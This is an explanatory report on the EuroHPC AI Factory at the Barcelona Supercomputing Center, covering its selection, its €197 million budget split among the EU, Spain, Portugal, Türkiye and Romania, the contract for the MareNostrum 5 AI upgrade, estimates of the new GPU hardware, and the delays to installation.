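# The EuroHPC AI Factory at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center: selection, funding, upgrade and services

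## What an AI Factory is and how Barcelona was selected

The BSC AI Factory is a publicly funded centre at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) that offers companies, public bodies and researchers computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), along with data, training and expert help. Spain runs it jointly with Portugal, Türkiye and Romania. It is one of 19 AI Factories across Europe, each built around a supercomputer. EuroHPC, the European body in charge of them, chose Barcelona on 10 December 2024 as one of the first seven. The plan had a budget of about €198 million and relied on an upgrade of MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer BSC had inaugurated a year earlier.

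### The centre, the European body and the machine

BSC is Spain's national supercomputing centre (Centro Nacional de Supercomputación). Five generations of its main machines have been named MareNostrum, and the current one is in a new building beside the chapel that houses earlier systems. BSC also works with the Spanish Supercomputing Network, an alliance of 14 organisations with machines across the country. When it announced the selection, BSC (2024) said that the AI Factory would rely on this network too.

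The EU created the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) in 2018 to buy and run supercomputers jointly with participating countries, which include some outside the Union, such as Norway and Türkiye. A national centre like BSC, which the EU calls the "hosting entity", houses and operates each machine. Scientists and companies from anywhere in Europe can apply for computing time on any of them. By June 2026 EuroHPC JU had procured 12 supercomputers, according to its *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026), up from nine in September 2024.

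MareNostrum 5 is divided into partitions, each with its own kind of hardware, to which users send jobs separately. BSC's *MareNostrum 5* lists four. The general-purpose partition has 6,408 standard nodes (a node is a single computer within the larger machine) and 72 nodes with faster memory. Its peak speed is about 46 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). The accelerated partition, which is best suited to AI, has 1,120 nodes with four Nvidia Hopper GPUs each, 4,480 in all. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Two "next generation" partitions use newer Nvidia hardware. BSC puts the peak of the whole machine at 314 petaflops. For the accelerated partition alone, BSC gives 230 petaflops in one place and 260 in another, while TOP500's *MareNostrum 5 ACC* gives 249.

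Actual speeds are lower than these theoretical peaks. TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their measured speed on LINPACK, a standard test. The accelerated partition entered the list in eighth place in November 2023 and reached 175.3 petaflops by June 2024. Its measured speed was unchanged two years later, but its rank fell as faster machines joined the list. It was 11th by November 2024, when Spain was applying for the AI Factory, and 16th by June 2026. In the latest list, published on 16 November (TOP500, 2026), it is 18th, and EuroHPC JU gives the general-purpose partition's rank as 68th.

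These ranks are a poor guide to a machine's value for AI because LINPACK uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI work mostly uses shorter numbers, which the same chips process much faster. Speeds are therefore comparable only at the same numerical precision. For the GPU partition of Leonardo, the EuroHPC machine in Bologna, EuroHPC JU gives 240 petaflops by the usual measure and up to 10 exaflops (10,000 petaflops) for 16-bit AI calculations.

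### What the EU means by an AI Factory

The idea dates from 13 September 2023, when the European Commission announced that it would open the EU's supercomputers to startups working on trustworthy AI to train their models. EuroHPC JU had the machines, but EU governments judged that none of the six objectives in its 2021 founding regulation allowed it to offer AI developers tailored computing power and services. The *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) therefore added a seventh, to develop and operate AI factories. The Council of the European Union adopted it on 17 June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1732, and it entered into force on 9 July.

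In law, an AI factory is an entity that provides a supercomputing service for AI from one or more sites. It must have either a supercomputer designed mainly for AI or an AI partition of a more general one. It must also have an associated data centre, provide dedicated access and specialised support for AI users, and attract and pool people with the skills to use the machines. EuroHPC JU (2024) listed the intended users as startups, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), larger industry, universities and the public sector. The EU defines an SME as a business with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets.

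Two parts of this definition mattered for Barcelona. First, an AI partition is enough, so a centre with a general scientific machine could qualify without buying a whole new one. The amendment expressly allowed EuroHPC JU to upgrade its existing supercomputers to increase their AI capabilities. Second, the definition requires more than hardware, so a centre that installed thousands of GPUs but served only its usual academic users would not qualify.

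The amendment also requires centres to use supercomputers with an AI upgrade primarily to develop and test large general-purpose models and new AI applications, or to run large AI algorithms on scientific problems. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating countries sit, must set special access conditions, including dedicated access for startups and SMEs. Only projects for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible.

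### The call and the criteria

EuroHPC JU (2024) announced on 26 July that it would invite applications along two tracks, and on 10 September it opened two calls for expressions of interest. As set out in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls* (2024), they gave applicants three ways to become an AI Factory:

- buy a new supercomputer designed for AI and build services around it;
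- upgrade an existing EuroHPC supercomputer with AI hardware and build services around that;
- build services around an existing EuroHPC supercomputer, without a new machine or an upgrade.

One call covered new machines and upgrades, and the other covered services alone. Under either call, an applicant could add an experimental platform, a smaller system for trying out new AI computing technology. EuroHPC JU capped the EU's contribution at €200 million for each new or upgraded machine, with possible increases if money remained. It capped the contribution for setting up and running each factory at €15 million over three years. Both calls stayed open until the end of 2025, with an application deadline every three months. The first deadline was 17:00 on 4 November 2024, eight weeks after the launch.

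The amended regulation lists the criteria for judging a host. Applicants had to show:

- an established data centre nearby, or a very fast connection to one;
- a vision, plans and the ability to meet the needs of AI startups, researchers and other AI users;
- relevant experience in the team that would run the support services;
- plans to work with other AI Factories and with related European programmes;
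- existing capabilities and future plans for training skilled people.

A centre that already hosted a EuroHPC machine also had to show that the machine had enough computing power to train large general-purpose models. Four of the five listed criteria concern people, services and cooperation, which favoured established centres such as BSC, which already had users and support staff.

### A late application and a full set of winners

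Spain's application seems to have missed the first cut-off. On 11 November, a week after the cut-off, the Commission announced that it had received seven proposals. It counted Spain's among them, but Agence Europe reported in *Commission examines seven applications to set up European “AI factories”* that the Spanish application was still "due to be submitted shortly", and the news site EUbusiness described it as finished but "expected imminently". In October the Governing Board had declined to extend the first deadline, but EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 58/2024* (2024) covered only the call for services around existing machines, and Barcelona's upgrade fell under the other call.

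An independent panel of experts evaluated the seven proposals, and EuroHPC JU announced on 10 December 2024 that all of them had succeeded. The first round was thus more a test of whether each proposal was good enough than a competition between sites. The table lists the winners as given in EUbusiness' *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories* (2024).

| Country | AI Factory and host | Supercomputer | Partner countries |
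|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | BSC AIF, Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Upgrade of MareNostrum 5, plus an experimental platform | Portugal, Romania, Türkiye |
| Finland | LUMI AIF, CSC, Kajaani | New, plus an experimental platform | Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway, Poland |
| Italy | IT4LIA, CINECA, Bologna | New | Austria, Slovenia |
| Germany | HammerHAI, University of Stuttgart | New | – |
| Luxembourg | Meluxina-AI, LuxProvide, Bissen | New | – |
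| Sweden | MIMER, University of Linköping | New | – |
| Greece | Pharos, GRNET, Athens | DAEDALUS, a EuroHPC machine already on order | – |

Five of the seven sites were to install new supercomputers, and only Spain chose to upgrade an existing one. MareNostrum 5 was only a year old, and BSC already had a building, cooling and power for it. EuroHPC JU puts the data centre's electrical capacity at 20 megawatts. The machine's accelerated partition drew about 4.2 megawatts during its TOP500 test.

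### What BSC proposed

BSC and its partners organised their proposal around three pillars, according to EuroHPC JU's profile of the factory. The first is a set of services for AI users, including computing time, technical support, training courses and startup accelerators. The second is an upgrade of MareNostrum 5 that adds partitions for training AI models and for inference (running trained models). The third is the experimental platform.

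Official descriptions of that platform differ. EuroHPC JU presents it as a place to test new computing technologies as they come onto the market. The Spanish government described it in La Moncloa's *The Government will invest nearly 62 million euros* (2024) as a place where companies could test their own innovations before selling them. One system could serve both purposes, but a company with a nearly finished product would need different things from it than an engineer comparing chips.

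Each of the four countries takes part through a national institution. BSC represents Spain, and the Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia (FCT), the public agency that funds research, represents Portugal. Türkiye's member is its Scientific and Technological Research Council (TÜBİTAK), and Romania's is the National Institute for Research and Development in Informatics (ICI Bucharest). The services are also open to users from the other EuroHPC countries.

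EuroHPC JU lists the factory's key sectors as health, climate and agriculture, finance, law, energy, communications and media, and the public sector. The December 2024 announcements named somewhat different sectors. BSC's director, Mateo Valero, included pharmaceuticals and biotechnology but left out energy, and BSC mentioned chip design elsewhere in the same statement. Health, finance and public administration appear in all the main lists.

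Three months before the Spanish government presented the factory as a way to open Europe's supercomputers to companies, EuroHPC JU had written that industrial users could already apply for time on its machines. It was also running an access call specifically for AI. The government overstated the change when it said that only the research community could use the supercomputers at the time. The factory added a route for firms without supercomputing experience, with staff to guide them and hardware bought for their kind of work.

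BSC planned to begin deployment in 2025, "with the aim of being fully operational by the end ...". EuroHPC JU allowed a longer period, 2025 to 2026, for the seven factories together. BSC's schedule left about a year to procure, install and test the new hardware while building up the services. In October 2025, La Moncloa's *Spain gets a second AI factory* (2025) reported that the factory had launched its first services for businesses and would "soon be fully operational". The contract for the upgrade was signed only in January 2026, so the new hardware missed BSC's target.

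### From seven factories to nineteen

EuroHPC JU used the later cut-offs to enlarge the network quickly. In March 2025 it added six sites, in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia (era.gv.at, 2025). On 10 October it announced another six, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain, which brought the total to 19 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Romania gained its own factory and remained a partner in Barcelona's.

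Thirteen AI Factory Antennas, smaller national centres that each work with an existing AI Factory, extend the network to countries that do not host one. The European Commission named the locations in *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025). Seven are in EU members, including Belgium and Ireland, and six are in other countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Serbia. In June 2026 there were still 19 factories and 13 Antennas.

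Spain's second factory, 1HealthAI, is at the Galician Supercomputing Centre (CESGA), which belongs to the Spanish National Research Council and the Galician regional government. The factory has a planned investment of €82 million, less than half of Barcelona's, and focuses on the life sciences. Unlike Barcelona, it is to acquire a separate AI supercomputer and an experimental platform. Health is a target sector for both factories, so the two may offer similar help to biotechnology companies in Spain.

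### The separate plan for gigafactories

An AI Factory is much smaller than an AI gigafactory, a type of facility that the EU plans but has not yet built. The most advanced AI Factories are to have up to 25,000 AI processors, which the Commission considers enough only for mid-sized models. Gigafactories are meant for the largest models. The first seven AI Factories represented €1.5 billion of public investment, whereas the gigafactory call aims for more than €30 billion, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Gigafactories needed another change to the EuroHPC regulation, which the Council approved in December 2025.

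Spain wants to host an AI gigafactory at Móra la Nova, a town in southern Catalonia. The bidder is a public-private consortium separate from the BSC AI Factory. Its members include the state technology company SETT, the Catalan government, Telefónica, the construction group ACS, Banco Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The call was to close on 12 November 2026, but the Commission had received no bids by late October and moved the deadline to 3 December, as reported in Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In mid-November, the Catalan government made more than 132,000 square metres of industrial land available for the project, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

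## Who pays and what each share buys

The EU pays about half the cost of the BSC AI Factory. Spain pays most of the rest, and Portugal, Türkiye and Romania contribute smaller sums. The plan of December 2024 totalled €197.19 million, which BSC rounded up to "close to €198 million". The headline figure of €129 million from January 2026 covers only the new hardware for MareNostrum 5 and its maintenance.

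### The December 2024 budget

The table combines figures from two announcements of 10 December 2024. *El Gobierno de España invertirá cerca de 62 millones de euros* (2024), from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, gives the sums for EuroHPC JU, the Spanish government and Catalonia. BSC's announcement gives those for the other three countries. The percentages are calculated from these sums.

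| Contributor | € million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU (EU funds) | 98.33 | 49.9% |
| Spanish government | 61.76 | 31.3% |
| Government of Catalonia | 14.00 | 7.1% |
| Portugal | 15.60 | 7.9% |
| Türkiye | 6.50 | 3.3% |
| Romania | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **197.19** | **100%** |

National contributions total €98.86 million, about €0.5 million more than the EU's share. Spain and Catalonia together pay €75.76 million, which is about three quarters of the national total and 38% of the whole budget. Spain's ministries for digital transformation and science provide the central government's money.

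Portugal, Türkiye and Romania together contribute €23.1 million. According to the Spanish original of the government's announcement, this brings the national total, including Spanish and Catalan money, to €98.86 million. In the English version published by La Moncloa, the three countries wrongly appear to be contributing the full €98.86 million.

Some of the national money also comes from the EU. According to FCT's *Portugal contributes to €129 million European Union investment*, Portugal is paying for its part of the AI upgrade from its Recovery and Resilience Plan, which the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund finances. FCT does not give the amount. If that money were counted as European, the EU's share would be somewhat more than half.

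### Two EU programmes

EuroHPC JU's €98.33 million comes from two EU programmes. The Digital Europe Programme, which supports the deployment of digital technology, pays for the machine. Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation programme, pays for the services and the experimental platform. EuroHPC JU set out this division when it opened its calls in September 2024. Across all the AI Factories, it planned to spend up to €800 million from Digital Europe on new and upgraded machines and up to €180 million from Horizon Europe on services and platforms.

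BSC's announcement three months later attributed the whole €98 million to Horizon Europe, omitting the larger source, Digital Europe. *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) reports that Digital Europe funds the EU's half of the hardware contract. That half is about €64 million, roughly two thirds of the EU's total contribution to the factory and less than a third of the €200 million that EuroHPC JU was prepared to pay for a single machine.

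The Horizon Europe money is a research and innovation grant to the four partner institutions, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. All four countries add their own money to the grant, as Sanz Ausàs (2026) noted in *AI Factories and High Performance Computing*, a presentation for BSC in March.

Slides that BSC AI Factory (2026) presented in Portugal in April also list the Connecting Europe Facility and Horizon 2020 as funders of the supercomputer, next to a picture label that mentions the AI upgrade. Horizon 2020 ended with the EU's 2014–2020 budget, so the listing almost certainly refers to the original MareNostrum 5.

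### What the money is for

BSC divides the budget among the three pillars of its proposal. Sanz Ausàs listed the services, the upgrade and the experimental platform alongside sums of €154 million, €42 million and €1.28 million. BSC marked the largest sum "TCO", for total cost of ownership, which is the cost of buying a system and running it over its life.

| Use | € million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
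| AI upgrade of MareNostrum 5 (total cost of ownership) | 154 | 78% |
| Services for users | 42 | 21% |
| Experimental platform | 1.28 | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **197.28** | **100%** |

The slides don't make it entirely clear which sum belongs to which item, but the arithmetic supports the matching in the table. Only €154 million is large enough to include the €129 million hardware contract, and a total cost of ownership makes sense for a machine but not for a programme of training and advice. BSC placed the €1.28 million next to the experimental platform, which leaves €42 million for services. The three sums also add up to within €0.1 million of the total the governments and EuroHPC JU announced, a difference rounding would explain.

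These three sums show how the partners planned to divide the money, not what they have spent. They appear in Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC AI Factory* (2025), a set of slides dated 6 November 2024, two days after the first application deadline and more than eight months before EuroHPC JU asked suppliers for bids. BSC was still using the same sums in March 2026, after the contract had been signed.

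Nearly four fifths of the budget goes to one machine. Services get about a fifth, even though the legal definition of an AI Factory gives them as much weight as the hardware. The experimental platform, the third pillar of the proposal, gets less than 1%.

The €42 million for services is hard to reconcile with EuroHPC JU's €15 million cap on the EU's contribution to setting up and running each factory. The EU could also pay no more than half the cost of the €154 million machine, or €77 million. Even if it had also paid for the whole experimental platform, the EU could have contributed at most about €93 million under those limits, some €5 million less than the €98.33 million it promised. If the EU instead pays half of everything, its share of the services comes to about €21 million. Either EuroHPC JU raised the cap, or the €42 million covers more than three years or includes costs outside the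 cap. The grant came from a separate call in 2025, so its terms may have differed from those of the original call.

### How €129 million fits into €154 million

The contract that EuroHPC JU announced on 26 January 2026 has a budget of about €129 million for the "acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of the system". EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of the AI upgrade* (2025), the notice that invited bids in July 2025, estimated the contract's value at €128,792,280. A consortium of Fujitsu's subsidiary Fsas Technologies and the telecoms company Telefónica won the contract for €128.79 million, according to Fujitsu's *Fsas Technologies and Telefónica to Install the MareNostrum 5 Expansion* (2026), so competition between bidders did not bring the price below the estimate.

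That leaves about €25 million between the contract and the €154 million in BSC's budget. The difference most likely pays for electricity, cooling and BSC's own staff to run the machine, though this is an inference. Such costs are part of a total cost of ownership but mostly fall outside a contract for equipment and maintenance. In its *AI Factories Update* (2026), EuroHPC JU likewise gives budgets for its supercomputers that cover only acquisition, and it contributes to operating costs separately.

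The split between purchase and running costs is not exact, because Fujitsu's contract includes support and operational services until July 2029. If BSC's estimate of running costs covers the same period, from installation in 2026, the €25 million is about €8 million a year. The partners may instead have planned a more expensive machine in 2024 and later scaled it down, but this is less likely because BSC kept using the €154 million figure after the contract was signed.

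Two of the announcements describe the €129 million imprecisely. EuroHPC JU introduced it as the budget of "the BSC AI Factory" before specifying the hardware, so a reader could think the whole factory had become a third cheaper. Fujitsu said EuroHPC JU funded the contract, but EuroHPC JU, the buyer, provides only half the money, and Spain, Portugal and Türkiye provide the rest.

Spain's part of that half is €60 million, from the central government and Catalonia together. The summary of the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Adjudicada la ampliación del superordenador MareNostrum 5* (2026) is ambiguous on this point, but the body gives €60 million as the total for Spain and names both governments as its sources. The Catalan newspaper Ara reported the same in *Barcelona, AI factory* (2026).

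Half of the contract is €64.4 million, so Spain's €60 million leaves about €4.4 million for Portugal and Türkiye together. Those two countries had promised €22.1 million to the factory as a whole. The next table compares the contract with the 2024 plan. The figures in its last column are calculated, not taken from a published budget.

| Contributor | 2024 plan (€ million) | Hardware contract (€ million) | Left for everything else (€ million) |
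|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU | 98.3 | 64.4 | 33.9 |
| Spain and Catalonia | 75.8 | 60.0 | 15.8 |
| Portugal and Türkiye | 22.1 | 4.4 | 17.7 |
| Romania | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **197.2** | **128.8** | **68.4** |

The remaining €68.4 million closely matches the total of the other items in BSC's budget, which are €25 million for running the machine, €42 million for services and €1.28 million for the platform. This is good evidence that the €129 million is part of the original plan.

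The split between countries is less certain. Taken at face value, the figures mean that Portugal and Türkiye are putting four fifths of their money into running costs and services, while Spain is putting the same share into hardware. That is possible, since each country has to pay staff at its own institution. Alternatively, Portugal and Türkiye may have reduced their contributions since 2024, with Spain making up the difference, or the ministry's €60 million may include costs outside the contract.

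Romania's €1 million presumably goes to the services grant, which it co-finances. Romania is not among the contract's funders, and the BSC AI Factory's April slides do not list it in the consortium that hosts the machine.

### What a share buys

Contributions to the machine buy computing time. EuroHPC JU and the BSC AI Factory consortium are to allocate the upgraded system's resources jointly, "in line with their respective investments". Each side pays half of the contract, so each should control about half of the computing time.

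The legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (Council of the European Union, 2024), the amendment that created the AI Factories. It makes the EU's share of time on its larger and AI-optimised machines directly proportional to its share of the total cost of ownership, up to 50%. That total includes running costs, so a partner that paid half the purchase price but a smaller part of the electricity bill would get less than half of the time.

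The EU's share of time on the Barcelona upgrade depends on the rate at which it pays running costs, and EuroHPC JU's documents point to two different rates. Under the regulation, the EU pays the same percentage of an upgrade's additional running costs as it pays for the original machine. It put up 50% of the investment in MareNostrum 5, according to Daily Sabah (2023), so the same rate would give it half of the time on the upgrade. However, EuroHPC JU's January 2026 presentation gives a general rate of 35% for upgrades. At that rate, the EU would cover about €73 million of the €154 million, and its share of the time would fall to just under 48%. A 50% share is the better estimate, because the regulation reserves the 35% rate for upgrades to an older class of smaller machines and the EU's overall contribution to the factory is almost exactly half.

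The hosting agreement, the contract between EuroHPC JU and BSC, sets the exact terms. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board approved a model agreement specifically for AI upgrades on 20 December 2024, in *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024). Any departure from the model needs the Board's approval. The January 2026 announcement did not include percentages for the EU's share or each country's.

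How the consortium's half is divided could vary considerably depending on which payments count. Spain provided 35.13% of the investment in the original MareNostrum 5, Türkiye 9.87% and Portugal 5%. If the partners divided time on the upgrade according to their payments towards the hardware contract, Spain would have about 47% of the whole machine, and Portugal and Türkiye together a little over 3%. If they used the December 2024 pledges, excluding Romania's, Portugal and Türkiye would together have about 11%. Both calculations are illustrative, and the partners may have agreed on a different division.

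Companies and researchers can apply for time from the EU's half as well as from their own country's share, whatever their government paid. This is how a Romanian company could use the upgraded machine even though Romania did not help to buy it.

EuroHPC JU caps "AI for science" projects at 25% of its share of AI computing time, according to slides published in June 2025 by Adra (2025), the European association for AI, data and robotics. If the cap applies to the Barcelona upgrade individually, such projects could get at most an eighth of the machine's total time from EuroHPC JU. Researchers might get more from the consortium's half, where the partner countries have their own time to distribute.

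## The AI upgrade of MareNostrum 5

The AI upgrade adds two partitions to MareNostrum 5, one for training AI models and one for inference, along with new storage and software. EuroHPC JU ordered them in January 2026 from the consortium led by Fsas Technologies and Telefónica. The new hardware should roughly double the machine's AI computing capacity. BSC planned an opening ceremony for October 2026, but by early December neither BSC nor EuroHPC JU appeared to have confirmed that users could run jobs on the new partitions.

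### From tender to contract

EuroHPC JU published the call for tenders on 29 July 2025, with a deadline of 16:00 on 15 September. *MareNostrum5 AI-enabled Supercomputer upgrade* (2025), a listing on the Romanian tender-tracking site licitatia.ro, gives the deadline as 8 September, so EuroHPC JU may have extended it by a week after the call opened. BSC's end-2025 target left three and a half months after bids closed to choose a supplier, sign a contract, and deliver, install and test the hardware.

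The public description of the technical requirements is general. EuroHPC JU's official notice, *MareNostrum5 AI-enabled Supercomputer upgrade*, lists better GPUs for large-scale machine learning and hardware suited to deep learning, language processing and complex simulations. It also lists fast links between components, large storage and energy-efficient cooling. The description contains no minimum number of GPUs, target speed or power limit, which buyers normally put in the detailed specifications for bidders. EuroHPC JU used almost the same list six months later to describe the system it had bought, so the list is a better guide to its aims than to the winning design.

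EuroHPC JU announced the signed contract on 26 January 2026, 19 weeks after the deadline. Barcelona was ahead of at least two of the other sites chosen in December 2024. EuroHPC JU published *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026), the award notice for Bologna's machine, on 16 April and *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of MIMER Supercomputer* (2026), the notice for Linköping's, on 6 May. Award notices can appear weeks after a signature, so the real gap may be smaller.

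Fsas Technologies sells servers, storage and related services, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública describes it as Fujitsu's specialist arm for supercomputing and AI. Fsas and Telefónica are acting mainly as integrators, assembling other companies' equipment into a working system and then supporting it. According to Fujitsu, they will also set up remote access and extra layers of security because most users will connect from outside BSC.

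### Partitions, storage and sites

The ministry named four technology suppliers: Supermicro for hardware, VAST for storage, IBM for storage and software, and NVIDIA for hardware and software. The equipment is to occupy two linked spaces at BSC: the data centre at its headquarters, where MareNostrum 5 already runs, and the Torre Girona chapel.

The ministry did not say which partition goes where. Putting one in each building would make technical sense, because GPUs training a model together exchange data constantly, while an inference partition mainly needs a copy of the finished model.

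NVIDIA (2026) identified the main computing hardware on 22 June, at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg. The upgrade combines two of its products:

- The GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Very fast connections join all 72 GPUs, so software can treat them almost as one large processor.
- The GB200 NVL4 is a much smaller unit, with four GPUs and two ordinary processors on a single board. A centre can install as many boards as it needs and join them through a network.

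Both use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which succeed the Hopper chips in the existing accelerated partition. The GB300 uses a newer version of Blackwell with more memory.

The links matter because a large model does not fit on one GPU. Vicente (2025), in *MareNostrum 5 System and Support*, reported that BSC trained its multilingual language model ALIA-40B on MareNostrum 5 for more than eight months. The model has 40 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone fill 80 gigabytes, but each GPU in the existing machine has 64 gigabytes of memory. Training takes several times more memory because the system also stores the corrections it is about to make to each parameter. The work therefore has to be spread over many GPUs, which exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, these expensive chips sit idle until the data arrives.

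Inside an NVL72 rack, each GPU can send data to the others at up to 900 gigabytes per second. The upgrade's InfiniBand network, which joins separate racks and boards, carries up to 100 gigabytes per second on each port. In the existing accelerated partition, each GPU has a network link of 25 gigabytes per second.

NVIDIA did not say which product serves which partition. The NVL72 is the more natural choice for training large models because it connects 72 GPUs through the fastest network, while the four-GPU boards would suit inference with small and medium-sized models. But NVIDIA also sells the NVL72 for inference with very large models, so BSC could have chosen the reverse.

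Storage could already limit large training runs. Vicente, who manages user support at BSC, noted that training of large language models scales well up to 256 of the existing GPUs. At 512, efficiency begins to fall but is still fairly good, and the file system can slow larger runs. A single training job can therefore make good use of only about a ninth of the 4,480 GPUs. During training, the GPUs continually read data and regularly save copies of the partly trained model so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. The existing disks can read 1.6 terabytes per second and write 1.2, but they serve the whole machine. The upgrade includes a separate high-performance file system for AI, though neither BSC nor its suppliers seem to have published its size or speed.

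The software could matter as much to companies as the chips. In October 2025, users could not reach the internet from MareNostrum 5, which made it hard to set up the usual Python tools. BSC's support staff installed packages on request. BSC also accepted only one type of container (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run). A startup used to commercial cloud services would find this restrictive. The contract includes "specialised software", but it is unclear from the announcements whether these restrictions will change.

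### What 20 and 33 exaflops mean

NVIDIA put the upgrade's performance at up to about 20 exaflops for training and 33 for inference. These figures are not directly comparable with the existing machine's peak speed of 314 petaflops, because they refer to different kinds of arithmetic.

The 314-petaflop figure, which *Introducing MareNostrum5* (Banchelli, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2025) also gives, is for 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI uses shorter numbers, and each halving of their length roughly doubles a chip's speed. Inference can use the shortest numbers because, unlike training, it doesn't need to record tiny adjustments to the model.

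NVIDIA did not state the precision behind its June figures, but the figures for the other machines in the same announcement are a strong clue. They work out at about 10 petaflops per GPU for training and 20 for inference. Those are a Blackwell GPU's peak rates for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, respectively, with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because they involve a zero. Developers have to prepare a model specially to use sparsity, and most training runs do not use it. Without it, the training figure would be about 10 exaflops.

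Vicente's slides allow a fairer comparison. They list a combined peak of 4.48 exaflops for the existing GPUs in 16-bit AI calculations, or 1 petaflop each. Moving to 8-bit numbers doubles that to about 9 exaflops, and counting sparsity doubles it again to about 18. NVIDIA's figure of 20 exaflops is on the same basis, so the upgrade roughly doubles MareNostrum 5's capacity for training. The gain for inference is somewhat larger, because the existing Hopper chips have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. These are theoretical peaks, and faster links and storage could make the practical gain larger for big models.

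The figures of 20 and 33 exaflops probably both describe the whole upgrade, measured in two ways, rather than the training and inference partitions separately. NVIDIA gave two figures for every machine in the announcement, including Mimer in Sweden, which has a single set of 400 GPUs.

### The number of GPUs and the power they need

Neither EuroHPC JU nor NVIDIA gave a GPU count for Barcelona in its announcements, but the count can be estimated from the other machines in NVIDIA's June release. The last column of the table is calculated from NVIDIA's figures.

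| Machine | GPUs | Training (exaflops) | Inference (exaflops) | Training petaflops per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA, Bologna | over 8,000 | 82 | 164 | about 10 |
| **AI upgrade, Barcelona** | **about 2,000 (estimate)** | **about 20** | **33** | **10 (assumed)** |
| Blue Swan, Bavaria | 1,000 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| HammerHAI, Stuttgart | over 850 | about 8 | 15 | about 9 |
| Mimer, Linköping | 400 | 4 | about 7 | 10 |

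At 9 to 11 petaflops per GPU, 20 exaflops would take 1,800 to 2,200 GPUs. The inference figures give a slightly lower estimate, 1,500 to 1,900, but they are less reliable here because the GB300 and GB200 differ more in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit.

The €129 million contract price is consistent with about 2,000 GPUs, or about €64,000 per GPU including storage, networking and maintenance. If NVIDIA's two figures described separate partitions, Barcelona would have about 3,600 GPUs at about €35,000 each, which would be low for equipment of this kind.

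Barcelona's upgrade is a medium-sized system. It has about a quarter of the training capacity of IT4LIA, two and a half times that of HammerHAI and five times that of Mimer. It falls far short of the 25,000 processors that the Commission expects in the most advanced AI Factories. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine in operation, has about 24,000 of NVIDIA's older combined processor-and-GPU chips, according to EuroHPC JU. But BSC also keeps its 4,480 existing Hopper GPUs, whereas HammerHAI and Mimer are entirely new machines.

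The partners do not appear to have published the upgrade's power draw either. A GB300 NVL72 rack uses roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, so 2,000 GPUs in such racks would need nearly 4 megawatts. The four-GPU boards use somewhat less per GPU, so a reasonable estimate for the whole upgrade is 3 to 4 megawatts, before cooling. The existing accelerated partition drew about 4.2 megawatts in its TOP500 test. Vicente gives 5.7 megawatts for the general-purpose partition in the same test and up to 0.55 for disk and flash storage. With the upgrade, the total would be about 14 megawatts, within the data centre's 20-megawatt capacity.

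### Delay and present status

When EuroHPC JU announced the contract, it expected installation to start in early 2026. The Spanish ministry promised installation during the first half of the year. On 22 June, NVIDIA still wrote that its systems "will expand" MareNostrum 5, and BSC's director, Mateo Valero, also spoke of the upgrade in the future tense.

In late September, Noticia's *Глава Nvidia приедет в Барселону на открытие новых ИИ-мощностей MareNostrum 5*, a short item on a Russian-language site about Spain, announced an opening ceremony for MareNostrum 5's new AI capacity on 13 October. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to appear with Valero at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. BSC had already set up a registration page and was approving guests individually.

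About a week after the planned ceremony, NVIDIA published a blog post about BSC's startup programme. On 22 October, Rojas (2026) reported in *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups* that NVIDIA had called the extension "upcoming" and said it "will deliver" computing time. Rojas did not mention a ceremony or a visit by Huang.

These accounts may differ because supercomputing centres often hold a ceremony while they are still testing a machine and moving software onto it, before they open it to ordinary users. BSC may also have postponed the event, or NVIDIA may have reused an older description. As of 5 December 2026, there was no clear public evidence that the ceremony took place or that outside users had begun work on the new partitions. The factory's customers have been using the existing machine in the meantime.

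MareNostrum 5's TOP500 ranks from June and November 2026 belong to its two older partitions. The lack of a result for the GB300 racks does not settle the matter, since operators choose whether to submit one. BSC would have little reason to do so because NVIDIA gave those chips very little capacity for the 64-bit arithmetic that the TOP500 test measures.

Even if BSC opened the new partitions in December, they would be about a year later than the target it set in 2024. The delay also shortens the period of supported service, because the contractors' support ends in July 2029, three years after the planned end of installation. Unless the partners extend that support, users who start in early 2027 will have about two and a half years of it, on chips that NVIDIA's newer products will by then have overtaken.

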